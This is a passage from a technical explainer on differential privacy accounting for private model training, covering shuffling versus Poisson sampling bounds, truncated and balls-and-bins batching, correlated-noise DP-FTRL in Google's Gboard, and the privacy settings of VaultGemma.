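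The main example has one epoch of 10,000 steps, so q = 1/10,000 for Poisson sampling, and δ = 10⁻⁶. With σ = 0.5, ε is below 1.96 under Poisson sampling and above 10.994 under shuffling. If the program always uses the data in the same order, ε is about 10.997, so shuffling adds almost no privacy here. With more noise (σ = 1.3), ε is below 0.031 under Poisson sampling and above 0.26 under shuffling.

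Shuffling helps so little at σ = 0.5 because a δ of 10⁻⁶ depends on rare, extreme outcomes. The decisive threshold is about C = 4.25 (calculation). This is 4.5 standard deviations above the mean of 2 for the protected record's batch, but 8.5 standard deviations above the mean for any other batch, so it is practically impossible for any of the 9,999 others to reach it. An output that high therefore identifies the record's batch even if the attacker doesn't know the order.

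At a smaller σ, comparing δ at a fixed ε shows the difference clearly. With σ = 0.4 and 10,000 steps, Poisson sampling satisfies ε = 4 with δ below 1.18 × 10⁻⁵. Shuffling at the same ε needs a δ of at least 0.226, which is too large to give a useful guarantee.

### Shuffling over several epochs

In *Scalable DP-SGD*, Chua, Kumar and colleagues (2024) extended the lower bound to several epochs. They distinguished programs that shuffle once and keep that order from those that reshuffle before every epoch.

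With a single shuffle, the protected record is in the same position in every epoch. An attacker can average the matching batches over E epochs, which reduces the noise from σ to σ/√E. The single-epoch formula then applies with that smaller noise.

These results let us compare shuffling with the two values for σ = 0.8, q = 0.001 and T = 10,000, a run of 10 epochs with 1,000 batches each. In a fixed order, each epoch amounts to one Gaussian release of the record, so the whole run has μ = √10/0.8 ≈ 3.95. The exact Gaussian formula then gives ε ≈ 25.9 at δ = 10⁻⁶ (calculation). This is an upper bound for both kinds of shuffling, because shuffling never gives a larger ε than a fixed order. For a single shuffle, the lower bound is also about 25.9, because the averaged noise is too small to hide which batch contains the record.

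With a new shuffle before each epoch, a lower bound follows from the first epoch alone:

1. Take C = 5.6. With the record present, its own batch exceeds C with probability Φ(−3.6/0.8) = Φ(−4.5) ≈ 3.4 × 10⁻⁶.
2. With a blank in its place, the probability is Φ(−4.6/0.8) = Φ(−5.75) ≈ 4.5 × 10⁻⁹.
3. The other 999 batches add 999 · Φ(−7) ≈ 1.3 × 10⁻⁹ to both figures.
4. So e^ε must be at least (3.4 × 10⁻⁶ − 10⁻⁶)/(5.7 × 10⁻⁹) ≈ 420, which means ε ≥ 6.0.

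The other nine epochs cannot lower this, since an attacker is free to ignore them.

| How the program forms batches | ε at δ = 10⁻⁶ |
|---|---|
| Poisson sampling | 0.96 |
| New random subset of fixed size at every step | 15.26 |
| New shuffle before each epoch | between 6.0 and 25.9 (calculation) |
| One shuffle, then the same order | about 25.9 (calculation) |
| Fixed order, no shuffle | about 25.9 (calculation) |

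The bounds for repeated shuffling are typically this far apart. Chua and colleagues also tried using earlier theorems about shuffling to get upper bounds, but found that in many settings these bounds were no better than the fixed-order value. They call finding a tight upper bound an open problem.

Developers can still safely report the fixed-order ε, which holds for any order that does not depend on the data, as long as each record appears once per epoch. This includes orders from data loaders that mix records only within a small buffer, which the lower bounds do not cover. For the MNIST run, 100 epochs at σ = 4 give μ = 10/4 = 2.5, so ε ≈ 13.2 at δ = 10⁻⁵ (calculation). Abadi and colleagues' code shuffled its images, so 13.2 is a safe value for a run like theirs, unlike 0.95. The true ε for shuffling may be much lower than 13.2, but the available theorems neither prove nor rule this out.

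TensorFlow Privacy has a function that prints a privacy statement for a training run, with a reminder that the calculation assumes Poisson sampling.

### Where Poisson sampling is the weaker choice

Poisson sampling can give a larger ε than other ways of forming batches. In an epoch of 10 batches with q = 0.1, a record has a 35% chance of never being in a batch and a 26% chance of being in two or more (calculation). A record in many batches leaks more than a record in exactly one. *How Private are DP-SGD Implementations?* proves that for any σ and any T above 1, Poisson sampling needs a larger δ than even a fixed order once ε is large enough.

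This has a practical effect only for weak guarantees. Chua and colleagues trained ad-click prediction models on a public dataset of about 46 million examples, varying ε from 1 to 256 at a batch size of 65,536. At low ε, Poisson sampling gave better models than shuffling, even though the comparison favored shuffling by using a lower bound on the noise it required. At high ε, shuffling did slightly better because it needed less noise.

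For the same σ, shuffling and Poisson sampling produced models of similar quality, so shuffling offers little gain in accuracy to offset its larger ε. In training without noise, Poisson sampling did somewhat worse, perhaps because it never uses some examples. After E epochs' worth of steps, the expected share of unused examples is about e^(−E), or 37% for one epoch and 0.7% for five.

### Poisson batches with a maximum size

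The main practical objection to Poisson sampling is that its batches vary in size. Many machine-learning systems compile a program for one batch shape, and Google's TPU chips require fixed shapes. Chua and colleagues solve this with truncated Poisson sampling. They choose a maximum size B, pad smaller batches with zero-weight blanks, and discard random records from larger ones.

They also show how to build the batches when the data do not fit in memory. They first randomly choose which batches each example will join. A distributed program then groups the examples by batch number and pads or truncates each group.

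Blanks do not affect privacy, but discarding records does, because a full batch again lets one record push another out. The simplest correction treats truncation as a rare failure. Let η be T times the probability that a Poisson batch exceeds B. A truncated run and an ordinary one are identical unless some batch exceeds B, so the probability of any outcome differs between them by at most η. Writing M for the ordinary run and M_B for the truncated one,

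Pr(M_B(D) ∈ S) ≤ Pr(M(D) ∈ S) + η ≤ e^ε · Pr(M(D′) ∈ S) + δ + η ≤ e^ε · Pr(M_B(D′) ∈ S) + δ + (1 + e^ε)η.

The extra δ is therefore T · (1 + e^ε) · Pr(batch > B).

In the MNIST run, batches average 600 images, with a standard deviation of about 24. With B = 800, a given batch exceeds B with probability about 2.4 × 10⁻¹⁵. At ε = 0.95, the extra δ is 10,000 × 3.59 × 2.4 × 10⁻¹⁵ ≈ 9 × 10⁻¹¹, far below the run's δ of 10⁻⁵ (calculation). However, blanks fill a quarter of the places in an average batch. With B = 700, the probability rises to about 3 × 10⁻⁵ and the extra δ exceeds 1, which makes the guarantee meaningless.

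That failure comes from the proof technique. Ganesh (2025), in *Tighter Privacy Analysis for Truncated Poisson Sampling*, treats a truncated step as a step with a larger shift instead of a complete loss of privacy. Suppose the attacker learns whether the other records alone would have filled the batch:

- If they would not, the step is an ordinary Poisson step with a shift of 1 and sampling rate q.
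- If they would, the shift is 2, and the protected record survives the truncation with a slightly lower probability than q.

The accountant computes a privacy loss distribution for each case, averages the two, weighted by how often each case occurs, and composes the result over T steps. For the MNIST run with B = 700, the second case occurs in about 3 or 4 steps in 100,000. It raises the variance of the total loss by about 0.01%, so ε stays at about 0.95 (calculation). Even B = 600, which truncates about half of all batches, gives an ε of about 1.6, between the values for Poisson and fixed-size sampling.

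Under add/remove, the formula is exact at both extremes. It gives the Poisson guarantee when B is so large that truncation never happens, and the fixed-size guarantee, with its doubled shift, when every record is always selected and the batch is then always truncated.

With this method, the probability of truncation depends on the number of records, which changes when someone joins or leaves. Ganesh considers this acceptable for a single training run but advises against combining the add/remove result with other private computations on the same data, a restriction that ordinary Poisson sampling does not have. Zero-out and replacement do not have this problem because both datasets have the same size. Google's dp_accounting library now includes the calculation.

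*Counting on Dummies* (2026) takes up a related case, truncated batches whose counts an observer can see.

### One random batch per epoch

Balls-and-bins sampling uses each record exactly once per epoch, as shuffling does, but the batches can differ in size. Each record is assigned independently and at random to one of the epoch's M batches. Because batch sizes aren't fixed, knowing the other records' batches doesn't help identify the protected record's batch. A developer can implement this much like an ordinary shuffle, by giving each record a random batch number and sorting by that number. The batches still need padding and, if shapes are fixed, a maximum size.

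A short calculation shows why its ε should be close to the Poisson value. For batch j, let r_j be the ratio of the two bell curves, with the record in that batch and without it. If the record is absent from the dataset, each r_j has mean 1 and variance v = e^(1/σ²) − 1. Under balls-and-bins sampling, the likelihood ratio for a whole epoch is the average

(r₁ + r₂ + … + r_M)/M = 1 + Σ(r_j − 1)/M,

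which has variance v/M. Under Poisson sampling with q = 1/M, it is the product of the factors 1 + (r_j − 1)/M. Multiplying them out gives the same expression plus terms that contain two or more of the r_j. Those extra terms come from the chance that the record is in several batches of the same epoch. When M is large they add little, and both methods have μ ≈ 0.194 in the run with σ = 0.8.

At very large ε, balls-and-bins sampling gives a stronger privacy guarantee than Poisson sampling. Even if an attacker learned which batch contained the record, the fixed-order guarantee would still hold, so balls-and-bins sampling can never be less private than fixed-order batching, while Poisson sampling can.

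Random allocation generalises this by using each record in exactly k of t rounds. Dong and colleagues studied it, as did Feldman and Shenfeld. Ertan and van Dijk (2026) note in *Fundamental Limitations of Favorable Privacy–Utility Guarantees for DP-SGD* that schemes in which each record takes part a fixed number of times match or exceed Poisson sampling.

Exact accounting is harder than for Poisson sampling because the rounds are not independent. A record that has used up its k rounds cannot be in the next one, so an accountant cannot simply compose T copies of a single step. *Fast Privacy Loss Accounting for Random Allocation via Multiscale FFT* (2026) applies the Fourier method to this problem, and *Trade-off Functions for DP-SGD with Subsampling based on Random Allocation* (2026) gives upper and lower bounds on the attacker's error rates.

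Some of these bounds loosen when training lasts several epochs. *Sampling-Free Privacy Accounting for Matrix Mechanisms under Random Allocation* (2026), which also covers noise correlated across rounds, finds the effect strongest for plain DP-SGD. In a test with four epochs of 100 batches and σ = 5, the privacy loss distribution behind its bound widened noticeably at the start of each new epoch.

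### Fixed-size batches under replacement

Halving σ works for fixed-size batches under add/remove. Under replacement, finding the exact ε is harder.

For Poisson sampling, Lebeda and colleagues prove that the worst case occurs when the replaced record's gradient is +1 in one dataset and −1 in the other, and all other gradients are zero. They also show that fixed-size sampling has a different privacy curve when one record is replaced. Koskela and colleagues had used the same pair of datasets and stated that the two curves were the same. In the worst case for fixed-size batches, the other records should have gradient −1 instead of 0, because then the attacker can also learn from which record was left out.

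A second difficulty is that the record's gradient can change from step to step, so the first dataset may have the unusual gradient in one step and the second dataset in the next. T steps can be divided between the two directions in T + 1 ways, and nobody has proved that one of these is the worst at every ε. With Laplace noise and only two steps, Lebeda and colleagues found three cases that were each the worst over some range of ε.

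Their accountant therefore combines the worst cases of both directions, the approach Bok compared with RDP accounting. This gives a valid upper bound, but in a run with σ = 4, q = 0.05 and 1,000 steps it was well above the best lower bound. Like Bok, they found that this approach does not always give a tighter bound than an RDP accountant. Lebeda and colleagues conjecture that for Gaussian noise the true curve equals the lower bound, which is also the curve for removing a record. If so, fixed-size sampling would have the same ε under replacement as under add/remove.

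### A noise threshold for shuffled and Poisson training

The lower bounds for shuffling so far require a separate numerical search for each setting. In January 2026, Ertan and van Dijk published a formula for when the noise is too low. It covers one epoch of M steps and measures privacy by an attacker's rates of false alarms and misses, which add up to 1 for pure guessing. Their measure κ is the largest value of (1 − false alarm rate − miss rate)/√2 that any attack can reach, so a larger κ means less privacy.

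For shuffled DP-SGD, at least one of these must hold:

σ ≥ 1/√(2 ln M), or κ ≥ (1/√8) · (1 − 1/√(4π ln M)).

In the proof, an attacker tests whether a record is present by looking at the largest of M numbers. After rescaling, each number has standard normal noise, and if the record is present, one of them is higher by 1/σ. The largest of M pure noise values is typically at most about √(2 ln M). If 1/σ exceeds this, the shifted number is larger than all the noise values about half the time, and the attacker detects the record.

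With M = 1,000, the threshold is σ ≈ 0.27. Below it, κ is at least 0.316, so some attack has error rates that add up to at most 0.55 (calculation). At δ = 10⁻⁸, this requires an ε of at least 0.96. The threshold falls very slowly as datasets grow. Ertan and van Dijk calculate 0.24 for ImageNet-1k, with about 1.3 million images in batches of 256, and 0.17 for a collection of 5.8 billion image–text pairs.

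The result extends to Poisson sampling with q = 1/M. A record then has a chance of about 1/e of never taking part, leaving nothing to detect. Otherwise it takes part at least once, so the same threshold applies with the bound on κ multiplied by 1 − 1/e ≈ 0.63. Balls-and-bins sampling leads to the same comparison as shuffling, so the shuffling bound also covers it.

These results assume the standard worst-case attacker, who sees every noisy update and knows each batch's size and the exact sum of the other records' clipped gradients. Subtracting that sum leaves only the protected record's contribution and the noise. The proof also assumes that the record's gradient reaches the clipping norm. Ertan and van Dijk contrast the worst-case attacker with a more realistic one who sees only the noisy updates, and they attribute the limit to the worst-case definition rather than to DP-SGD itself.

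A run can meet the threshold and still not be private. The run with σ = 0.8 has three times the noise required for M = 1,000, yet its ε with a single shuffle is about 25.9. Ertan and van Dijk used lower bounds from Chua and colleagues to calculate ε for runs exactly at the threshold. For CIFAR-10 with batches of 128 and σ ≈ 0.29, ε is at least 19.5 after one epoch and at least 219.2 after 25.

They also trained models at the threshold to measure the loss in accuracy. On CIFAR-10 with shuffled batches of 128, test accuracy after 25 epochs fell from 82.2% to 43.4%. The loss was smaller with larger batches, which average the noise over more examples. Accuracy fell from 79.5% to 61.9% with batches of 512, and from 54.5% to 48.3% with batches of 4,096. These figures probably overstate the unavoidable loss, because the researchers kept the optimiser settings they had chosen for training without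 noise and say they were not aiming for the best accuracy. One text classifier reached only 53.9% after 10 noisy epochs but 82.6% after 25, which suggests the settings suited some noisy runs badly.

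## Google's keyboard, 2022 to 2026: a budget without secret sampling

Gboard, Google's keyboard app for Android, learns to predict words from what people type on their phones. Its server cannot draw phones at random from a known population. A phone can join a training round only while it is idle, charging and on unmetered Wi-Fi, and the number of such phones changes with the time of day (Pillutla, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, *Correlated Noise Mechanisms for Differentially Private Learning*, 2025).

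*Toward provably private learning from federated data* (Daly, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) shows how uneven the selection can be. Google trained a Japanese model for 3,000 rounds over 38 days. About 35.5 million phones were available at some point, but only 8.5 million contributed. Another 20.5 million never received a task, and 6.5 million received at least one but finished none. The server was more likely to pick phones that were available often or at unpopular hours. No single sampling rate q describes this process, so Google could not claim amplification by subsampling, which also requires secrecy about who took part.

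Without amplification, DP-SGD loses a lot of accuracy unless ε is large. Google therefore moved to DP-FTRL (differentially private follow-the-regularised-leader), which Kairouz, McMahan and colleagues (2021) introduced in *Practical and Private (Deep) Learning Without Sampling or Shuffling*. DP-FTRL's guarantee holds for any order of the data, even one an attacker chooses. In *Federated Learning with Formal Differential Privacy Guarantees*, McMahan and Thakurta (2022) announced the first Gboard model trained with DP-FTRL, a next-word model for Spanish.

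### Noise that cancels earlier noise

With a fixed learning rate, the model after t rounds is the starting model plus a multiple of the sum of the first t noisy updates. Its accuracy therefore depends on the noise in this running sum. If every round adds independent noise with standard deviation σ, the noise in the sum has standard deviation σ√t after t rounds. DP-FTRL slows this growth by making each round's noise cancel part of the noise from earlier rounds.

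A small example with four rounds shows how. Let g₁ to g₄ be the true updates, with a clipping norm of 1. In each round the server draws fresh noise z with standard deviation σ, but it also subtracts half of the previous round's draw. The noisy updates are

- y₁ = g₁ + z₁
- y₂ = g₂ + z₂ − ½z₁
- y₃ = g₃ + z₃ − ½z₂
- y₄ = g₄ + z₄ − ½z₃

The noise in the sum of all four is z₄ + ½(z₁ + z₂ + z₃), with variance (1 + 3/4)σ² = 1.75σ². Independent noise would have a variance of 4σ².

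The cancellation has a privacy cost, because an attacker who sees every noisy update can undo it:

- y₁ = g₁ + z₁
- y₂ + ½y₁ = g₂ + ½g₁ + z₂
- y₃ + ½y₂ + ¼y₁ = g₃ + ½g₂ + ¼g₁ + z₃
- y₄ + ½y₃ + ¼y₂ + ⅛y₁ = g₄ + ½g₃ + ¼g₂ + ⅛g₁ + z₄

A phone that contributed only to round 1 now appears in four releases, each with independent noise, with weights 1, ½, ¼ and ⅛. For Gaussian noise, the privacy loss depends on the sum of the squared weights, 1 + 1/4 + 1/16 + 1/64 ≈ 1.33, which is the squared sensitivity, S². To protect the phone as much as one independent release with σ = 4 would, the server needs σ = 4 × √1.33 ≈ 4.61.

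Even with this extra noise, the running sums are more accurate from the second round on. The table shows the standard deviation of their noise (calculation).

| Running sum after round | Independent noise, σ = 4 | Correlated noise, σ = 4.61 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.0 | 4.6 |
| 2 | 5.7 | 5.2 |
| 3 | 6.9 | 5.6 |
| 4 | 8.0 | 6.1 |

The advantage grows with the number of training rounds, T. Pillutla and colleagues cancel a share of 1 − 1/√T of the previous noise, which is about 98% for T = 2,000. The noise in the last running sum then has a standard deviation about 6.7 times that of a single independent release with the same protection, compared with 44.7 times for independent noise (calculation). More complex patterns do even better, with an error that grows only with powers of the logarithm of T.

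Correlated noise makes single updates noisier, however. In a 40-round simulation by Pillutla and colleagues, switching from independent to correlated noise raised the average error in single gradients from 1.10 to 1.70 but lowered it in the running sums from 6.02 to 2.34.

Choquette-Choo, Pillutla and colleagues (2023), in *Correlated Noise Provably Beats Independent Noise for Differentially Private Learning*, derived the best long-run noise pattern for a simple task, estimating an average. At each step, it subtracts a share of every earlier draw, with smaller shares for older draws. When the learning rate η is small, the error from privacy noise is proportional to η² log²(1/η), compared with η for independent noise.

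The original DP-FTRL uses a binary tree to correlate its noise across rounds. Each round is a leaf, and each higher node holds the sum of the leaves below it. The server adds independent noise to every node and builds each running sum from as few nodes as possible. With eight rounds, for example, the sum of the first seven uses the nodes for rounds 1–4, rounds 5–6 and round 7.

Each update appears in four nodes of that tree, so S² = 4, and each node needs noise with variance 4σ² to match the privacy of one release with variance σ². The sum of the first seven rounds combines three nodes, so its noise variance is 12σ², higher than the 7σ² from independent noise. With 2,048 rounds, the tree has 12 levels, and the sum of the first 2,047 rounds combines 11 nodes. Its noise variance is 11 × 12σ² = 132σ², while independent noise would give 2,047σ² (calculation).

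### The number of rounds a phone joins, and the gap between them

S² rises when a phone joins more than one round. If a phone in the four-round example joins rounds 1 and 2 and sends the same update both times, which is the worst case, its weights in the four decoded releases are 1, 1½, ¾ and ⅜, so S² ≈ 3.95. If it joins rounds 1 and 4 instead, the weights are 1, ½, ¼ and 1⅛, so S² ≈ 2.58 (calculation). With independent noise, S² would be 2 in both cases.

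The gap matters because each contribution leaves a fading trace in later releases. A second contribution soon after the first adds to a trace that is still strong. In general, an accountant for DP-FTRL needs four inputs:

- the noise multiplier σ, which here describes the fresh noise z, before any cancellation
- the pattern of cancellation
- the largest number of rounds that any phone joins
- the smallest gap between two rounds that the same phone joins

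The accountant then finds the schedule within these limits that gives the largest S². Pillutla and colleagues show that if the weights are never negative and shrink steadily, the phone joins as early and as often as the limits permit in this schedule. With a minimum gap of 500 rounds, for example, the phone would join rounds 1, 501, 1,001 and so on.

The length of training matters mainly because each phone can join more rounds in a longer run. Without a limit on participation, a phone could join every round, and Pillutla and colleagues prove that independent noise would then give the smallest worst-case error in the running sums. Correlated noise improves on independent noise only if phones take part rarely.

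If an accountant does not count repeated participation, the ε it computes is too small. Kairouz and colleagues made this error in the conference version of the DP-FTRL paper and later corrected it. Their analysis of long runs with a single tree missed that one person can contribute to several leaves, and more than once to a higher node.

In the eight-round tree, a phone that joins rounds 1 and 3 contributes once to each of four nodes and twice to each of two others. The correct S² is 4 × 1² + 2 × 2² = 12, but treating the two contributions separately gives only 8 (calculation). After the correction, DP-FTRL still overtook DP-SGD with amplification, but in runs with many passes over the data it did so only at a larger ε.

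### What ρ measures, and how to convert it

Google reports the guarantee of these models as ρ, the single number of zero-concentrated differential privacy (zCDP). A procedure satisfies ρ-zCDP if its Rényi differential privacy at every order α above 1 is at most ρα. Gaussian noise fits this definition exactly. With squared sensitivity S² and noise multiplier σ,

ρ = S²/(2σ²).

One plain release with σ = 4 has ρ = 1/32, the same value as in the calculations for the MNIST run. The ρ values of successive releases add up, and δ is needed only to convert ρ to ε.

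The conversion to ε uses the same minimisation over α as the hand calculation for the MNIST run, with ρ in place of the cost c:

ε = ρ + 2√(ρ ln(1/δ)).

For ρ = 0.25 and δ = 10⁻¹⁰, ln(1/δ) ≈ 23.03 and ε ≈ 0.25 + 2√5.76 ≈ 5.0. This upper bound is valid but slightly loose. *Federated Learning of Gboard Language Models with Differential Privacy* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) reports 4.49 for the same ρ and δ, computed with a numerical accountant. Without amplification, DP-FTRL is equivalent to a single Gaussian release with μ = √(2ρ), so Balle and Wang's exact formula also applies and gives the same 4.49 (calculation).

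### More than twenty models in 2023

By 2023, Google had launched more than twenty Gboard language models trained with DP-FTRL, with ρ between 0.2 and 2. Xu and colleagues controlled participation with a timer that kept a phone out of training for a set period after it took part, usually between two and six days. They then worked out from the training records how often a phone could have taken part and how many rounds had separated its contributions.

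All the next-word models below used σ = 7 and at least 6,500 phones per round. The last column uses the simple conversion.

| Next-word model | Rounds | Most rounds per phone | Smallest gap | ρ | ε at δ = 10⁻¹⁰ (calculation) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Portuguese, Portugal | 530 | 8 | 54 | 1.86 | 14.9 |
| English, US | 2,800 | 7 | 371 | 1.31 | 12.3 |
| Portuguese, Brazil | 3,600 | 3 | 909 | 0.45 | 6.9 |
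| Spanish, Spain | 1,900 | 3 | 526 | 0.35 | 6.0 |
| English, US, with secure aggregation | 1,360 | 2 | 622 | 0.25 | 5.0 |

The model for Portugal had the shortest training in the table but the largest ε. Google estimated the model's population at only about 830,000 phones. At 6,500 phones per round, the server would have run out of new phones after about 128 rounds (calculation), so it had to reuse phones often. The model for Brazil trained almost seven times as long, but its population of about 16.6 million phones was large enough that no phone joined more than three rounds.

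Lengthening the timer alone could lower ρ substantially. The Spanish model of 2022 used a 24-hour timer, which gave a minimum gap of 313 rounds and ρ = 0.81. Its successor used a 144-hour timer, which raised the minimum gap to 526 rounds, and ρ fell to 0.35. The largest possible gap for that population was about 647 rounds. Reaching it is difficult because the timer is set in hours, the privacy accounting uses rounds, and the number of rounds per hour varies.

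These guarantees apply to each device separately, so they are weaker for a person who uses more than one. If someone's two phones join the same rounds, their combined influence can be twice as large, which multiplies ρ by four. For the newer Spanish model, ρ would rise to 1.4 and ε would rise from 6.0 to 12.8 (calculation). The reported values also leave out the privacy loss from tuning the settings and choosing the final version of the model. Xu and colleagues tuned the learning rate and clipping norm in smaller runs with 500 phones per round.

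### Encrypted uploads and a planned schedule

The system Daly and colleagues described in September 2026 separates collecting the data from training the model. In the older system, phones trained on their own text and sent back model updates. Now a phone encrypts its training data and uploads it once, and servers do all the training inside trusted execution environments, which are protected areas of a processor that hide a program's memory from the machine's operator and can prove which program is running.

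Because all uploads are available before training starts, the program no longer depends on which phones are charging. It can use each upload about equally often and space the uses as far apart as possible. For an English model, Google collected 11.8 million uploads and used 6,500 per round. One pass through them takes roughly 1,800 rounds, so two uses of the same upload can be about that far apart, and no upload has to be used more than three times in 5,000 rounds.

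| English model after 5,000 rounds | Older system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Most rounds per device | 8 | 3 |
| Smallest gap, in rounds | 561 | 1,822 |
| σ needed for ρ = 0.232 | 9.54 | 5.16 |

The new schedule needs 46% less noise for the same ρ. Rearranging the formula for ρ gives S² = 2ρσ², which is about 42 for the older system and about 12.4 for the new one, a ratio of 3.4. Reducing the number of appearances from eight to three explains a factor of 8/3 ≈ 2.7. The remaining factor of about 1.3 comes from the wider gap and from a cancellation pattern that the program fits to the new schedule (calculation).

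The older run used σ = 7.38, so its ρ at 5,000 rounds would have been 0.232 × (9.54/7.38)² ≈ 0.39 (calculation). These values of σ can't be used in an ordinary DP-SGD accountant. A single plain release with σ = 5.16 has a ρ of 0.019, about one-twelfth of this run's ρ.

As training continues, the noise required for a given ρ rises in jumps. With a gap of 1,822 rounds, no upload has to appear a fourth time until round 5,467 (calculation). At that point S² increases, and so does the required noise. Daly and colleagues recommend ending training just before such a jump. Using more uploads per round improves the signal-to-noise ratio for the same total number of uses, but beyond some point it does little to speed up learning.

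The new system also reaches more people. For a Japanese model, it collected 17.8 million uploads in about six days and used all of them. The older run took 38 days to get contributions from 8.5 million phones. At 6,500 uploads per round, 3,000 rounds use 19.5 million uploads, counting repeats, so no upload needs to be used more than twice (calculation).

### A threefold cut in ρ, in terms of epsilon

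Google tested English models from the new system in live use, with 3.5 million devices in each arm of the experiment. The best model had ρ = 0.215, compared with 0.641 for the one already in production. Typing speed and the share of words that users corrected did not change noticeably. Training took three weeks instead of two months.

The conversion at δ = 10⁻¹⁰ is:

1. For the new model, ε = 0.215 + 2√(0.215 × 23.03) ≈ 4.7.
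2. For the production model, ε = 0.641 + 2√(0.641 × 23.03) ≈ 8.3.

Dividing ρ by three therefore divides ε by only about 1.8, because ε grows roughly with the square root of ρ when ρ is small. The exact Gaussian formula gives lower values for both ε's, about 4.1 and 7.5, but almost the same ratio (calculation).

Daly and colleagues got the 0.641 by recalculating as if the production model had used the same noise mechanism as the new one. This makes the comparison fairer, but Google might have reported an ε other than 8.3 for the production model.

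### Why the new system still claims no amplification

The operator of the training pipeline cannot read the encrypted uploads, but it can see which ones the program fetches in each round. The sample is therefore not secret from the operator, so the guarantee has to hold against someone who knows the full schedule.

Daly and colleagues suggest two ways to hide which uploads a round uses. The system could shuffle the uploads in a way that outsiders can verify, so that the operator could not connect a fetched item to a particular upload. Or the program could fetch more uploads than it needs and secretly use a random subset. If it fetched 13,000 and used 6,500, for example, the operator would know only that each had a 50% chance of being used. Either change could lower the provable ε without adding noise.

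Hiding the sample would not be enough, because the standard accountants for random sampling require independent noise in each round. With correlated noise, one contribution affects many releases, so an accountant cannot simply add up the rounds. Pillutla and colleagues call efficient and nearly tight accounting for the general case an open problem.

They describe a solution for patterns in which a contribution affects only b consecutive decoded releases:

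1. Split the data into b equal groups.
2. Take the groups in a fixed cycle, one per round, and draw each batch from the current group by Poisson sampling.
3. By the time a group comes up again, its previous contribution has no further effect, so the two contributions never overlap in the same release.
4. Account for the run as DP-SGD with T/b steps and a sampling rate of bq, after dividing σ by the sensitivity of a single contribution.

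For the English run, b = 100 would give 50 steps with a sampling rate of about 0.055, instead of 5,000 steps with a rate of about 0.00055 (calculation). A larger b allows more noise to cancel but weakens the amplification. In a CIFAR-10 comparison that Pillutla and colleagues reproduce, correlated noise without amplification gave better accuracy than amplified DP-SGD from about ε = 3 upwards. With amplification, correlated noise was better at every ε tested. This suggests that Gboard could gain from combining the two techniques, though Google has not reported a run that does so.

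### What outsiders can verify, and what they must trust

The guarantees of 2023 assumed that Google ran the training as described. A phone's owner could, with considerable effort, inspect the software on the phone, but not what happened on the server. The new system makes the server's part of the calculation open to inspection:

1. Google publishes an access policy in a public log. The policy contains the full training program and digital fingerprints of the software that may run it.
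2. Before uploading, the phone checks that the log lists both the policy and the software of the service that manages the encryption keys.
3. The phone encrypts its data and ties the upload to that policy.
4. The key service, which also runs in trusted hardware, releases decryption keys only to machines that prove they are running the listed software.

An auditor can therefore read how the program clips, adds noise and calculates ρ. The program can also enforce a limit on ρ. In an example policy from Daly and colleagues, it stops with an error if ρ exceeds 0.58. Google can keep some processing of each person's data secret without weakening the guarantee, as long as the program applies it to each person separately and the public code still limits each person's influence.

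The system also prevents an accounting error that could follow a crash. If a program repeated a round whose result was already public, the operator might see the same data twice with different noise and could average the two results to remove some of the noise. The key service therefore records the last release. For example, a program that releases a model every 10 rounds and crashes in round 206 can restart from the saved state of any round from 200 to 205, but not from an earlier one.

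Outsiders can build the software from its source code and compare the fingerprints. Google Research's *Discovering new words with confidential federated analytics* describes an earlier use of the same framework in Gboard, for which Google also published the code. Publishing the code makes verification possible, but someone still has to read the program and check the mathematics. Phone owners also rely on their phones' software to carry out the check in step 2.

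The largest remaining assumption is that the hardware is secure. The system uses processors from AMD and Intel, and Daly and colleagues acknowledge that current trusted execution environments have known security limitations. One is side channels, which let an observer infer information about the data from a program's outward behaviour, such as its timing or memory use patterns. The calculated ρ covers only the results the program releases on purpose, not these leaks.

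A successful attack on the hardware could also expose more than before, because the servers now hold encrypted training data instead of model updates. To limit this risk, the decryption keys expire after a set period, such as 30 days, but the key service enforces the expiry only on a best-effort basis.

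## A language model trained from scratch, 2025: choosing delta and the protected unit

Google can protect everything a phone contributes to Gboard because each upload comes from one device. Text collected from the web has no such labels. In September 2025 Google released VaultGemma, a language model with 1 billion parameters that it trained entirely with DP-SGD on web documents, code and scientific articles. Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues (2025), in *VaultGemma*, report these settings:

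| Setting | Value |
|---|---|
| Guarantee | ε ≤ 2.0 at δ ≤ 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| Noise multiplier σ | 0.6143 |
| Average batch | 517,989 sequences |
| Steps T | 100,000 |
| Unit of privacy | one sequence of 1,024 tokens (words or word fragments) |
| Neighbouring datasets | one sequence replaced by a blank (zero-out) |
| Batches | Poisson sampling with a maximum size |
| Accountant | Google's PLD accountant |

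The hardware could process up to 2,048 × 4 × 64 = 524,288 sequences per step. This limit is 8.7 standard deviations above the average batch size, so truncating larger batches adds only about 10⁻¹² to δ (calculation).

Private training greatly reduced VaultGemma's accuracy. On TriviaQA, a test of factual knowledge, it scored 11.2%, compared with 39.8% for the non-private Gemma 3 model of the same size and 6.0% for GPT-2, a model from 2019. At its release, VaultGemma was the largest open model trained with differential privacy from the start, and researchers still use it as the standard example. *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues, September 2026) and *Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models* (November 2026) both use it as their privately pretrained model.

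### What delta would permit on its own

A procedure that publishes each record in full with probability δ, and otherwise ignores its data, satisfies differential privacy with ε = 0. Removing a record changes the output only if the procedure would have published that record, so no outcome's probability changes by more than δ. Yet on a dataset of n records, the procedure exposes nδ of them on average. The digit run used n = 60,000 and δ = 10⁻⁵. With those values, the procedure would expose 0.6 records on average and have about a 45% chance of exposing at least one (calculation).

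This is why *How to DP-fy ML* (2023), a practical guide to private training, recommends a δ well below 1/n. Here n counts units of privacy, which for VaultGemma means sequences. Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues give neither n nor the sampling rate q, but the settings they do give are enough to estimate both:

1. In a single round, the loss exceeds 2 when the noisy sum along the sequence's gradient passes z = σ² ln((e² − 1 + q)/q) + 1/2.
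2. At ε = 2, one round then needs a δ of q · Φ(−(z − 1)/σ) − (e² − 1 + q) · Φ(−z/σ).
3. For q = 5.4 × 10⁻⁵, z is about 4.91 and this δ is about 1.06 × 10⁻¹⁵. Losses this large are so rare that they almost never need two unlucky rounds, so the rounds simply add up, to 1.06 × 10⁻¹⁰.
4. The small losses from all the other rounds raise the total by about 5%, to the reported 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰.

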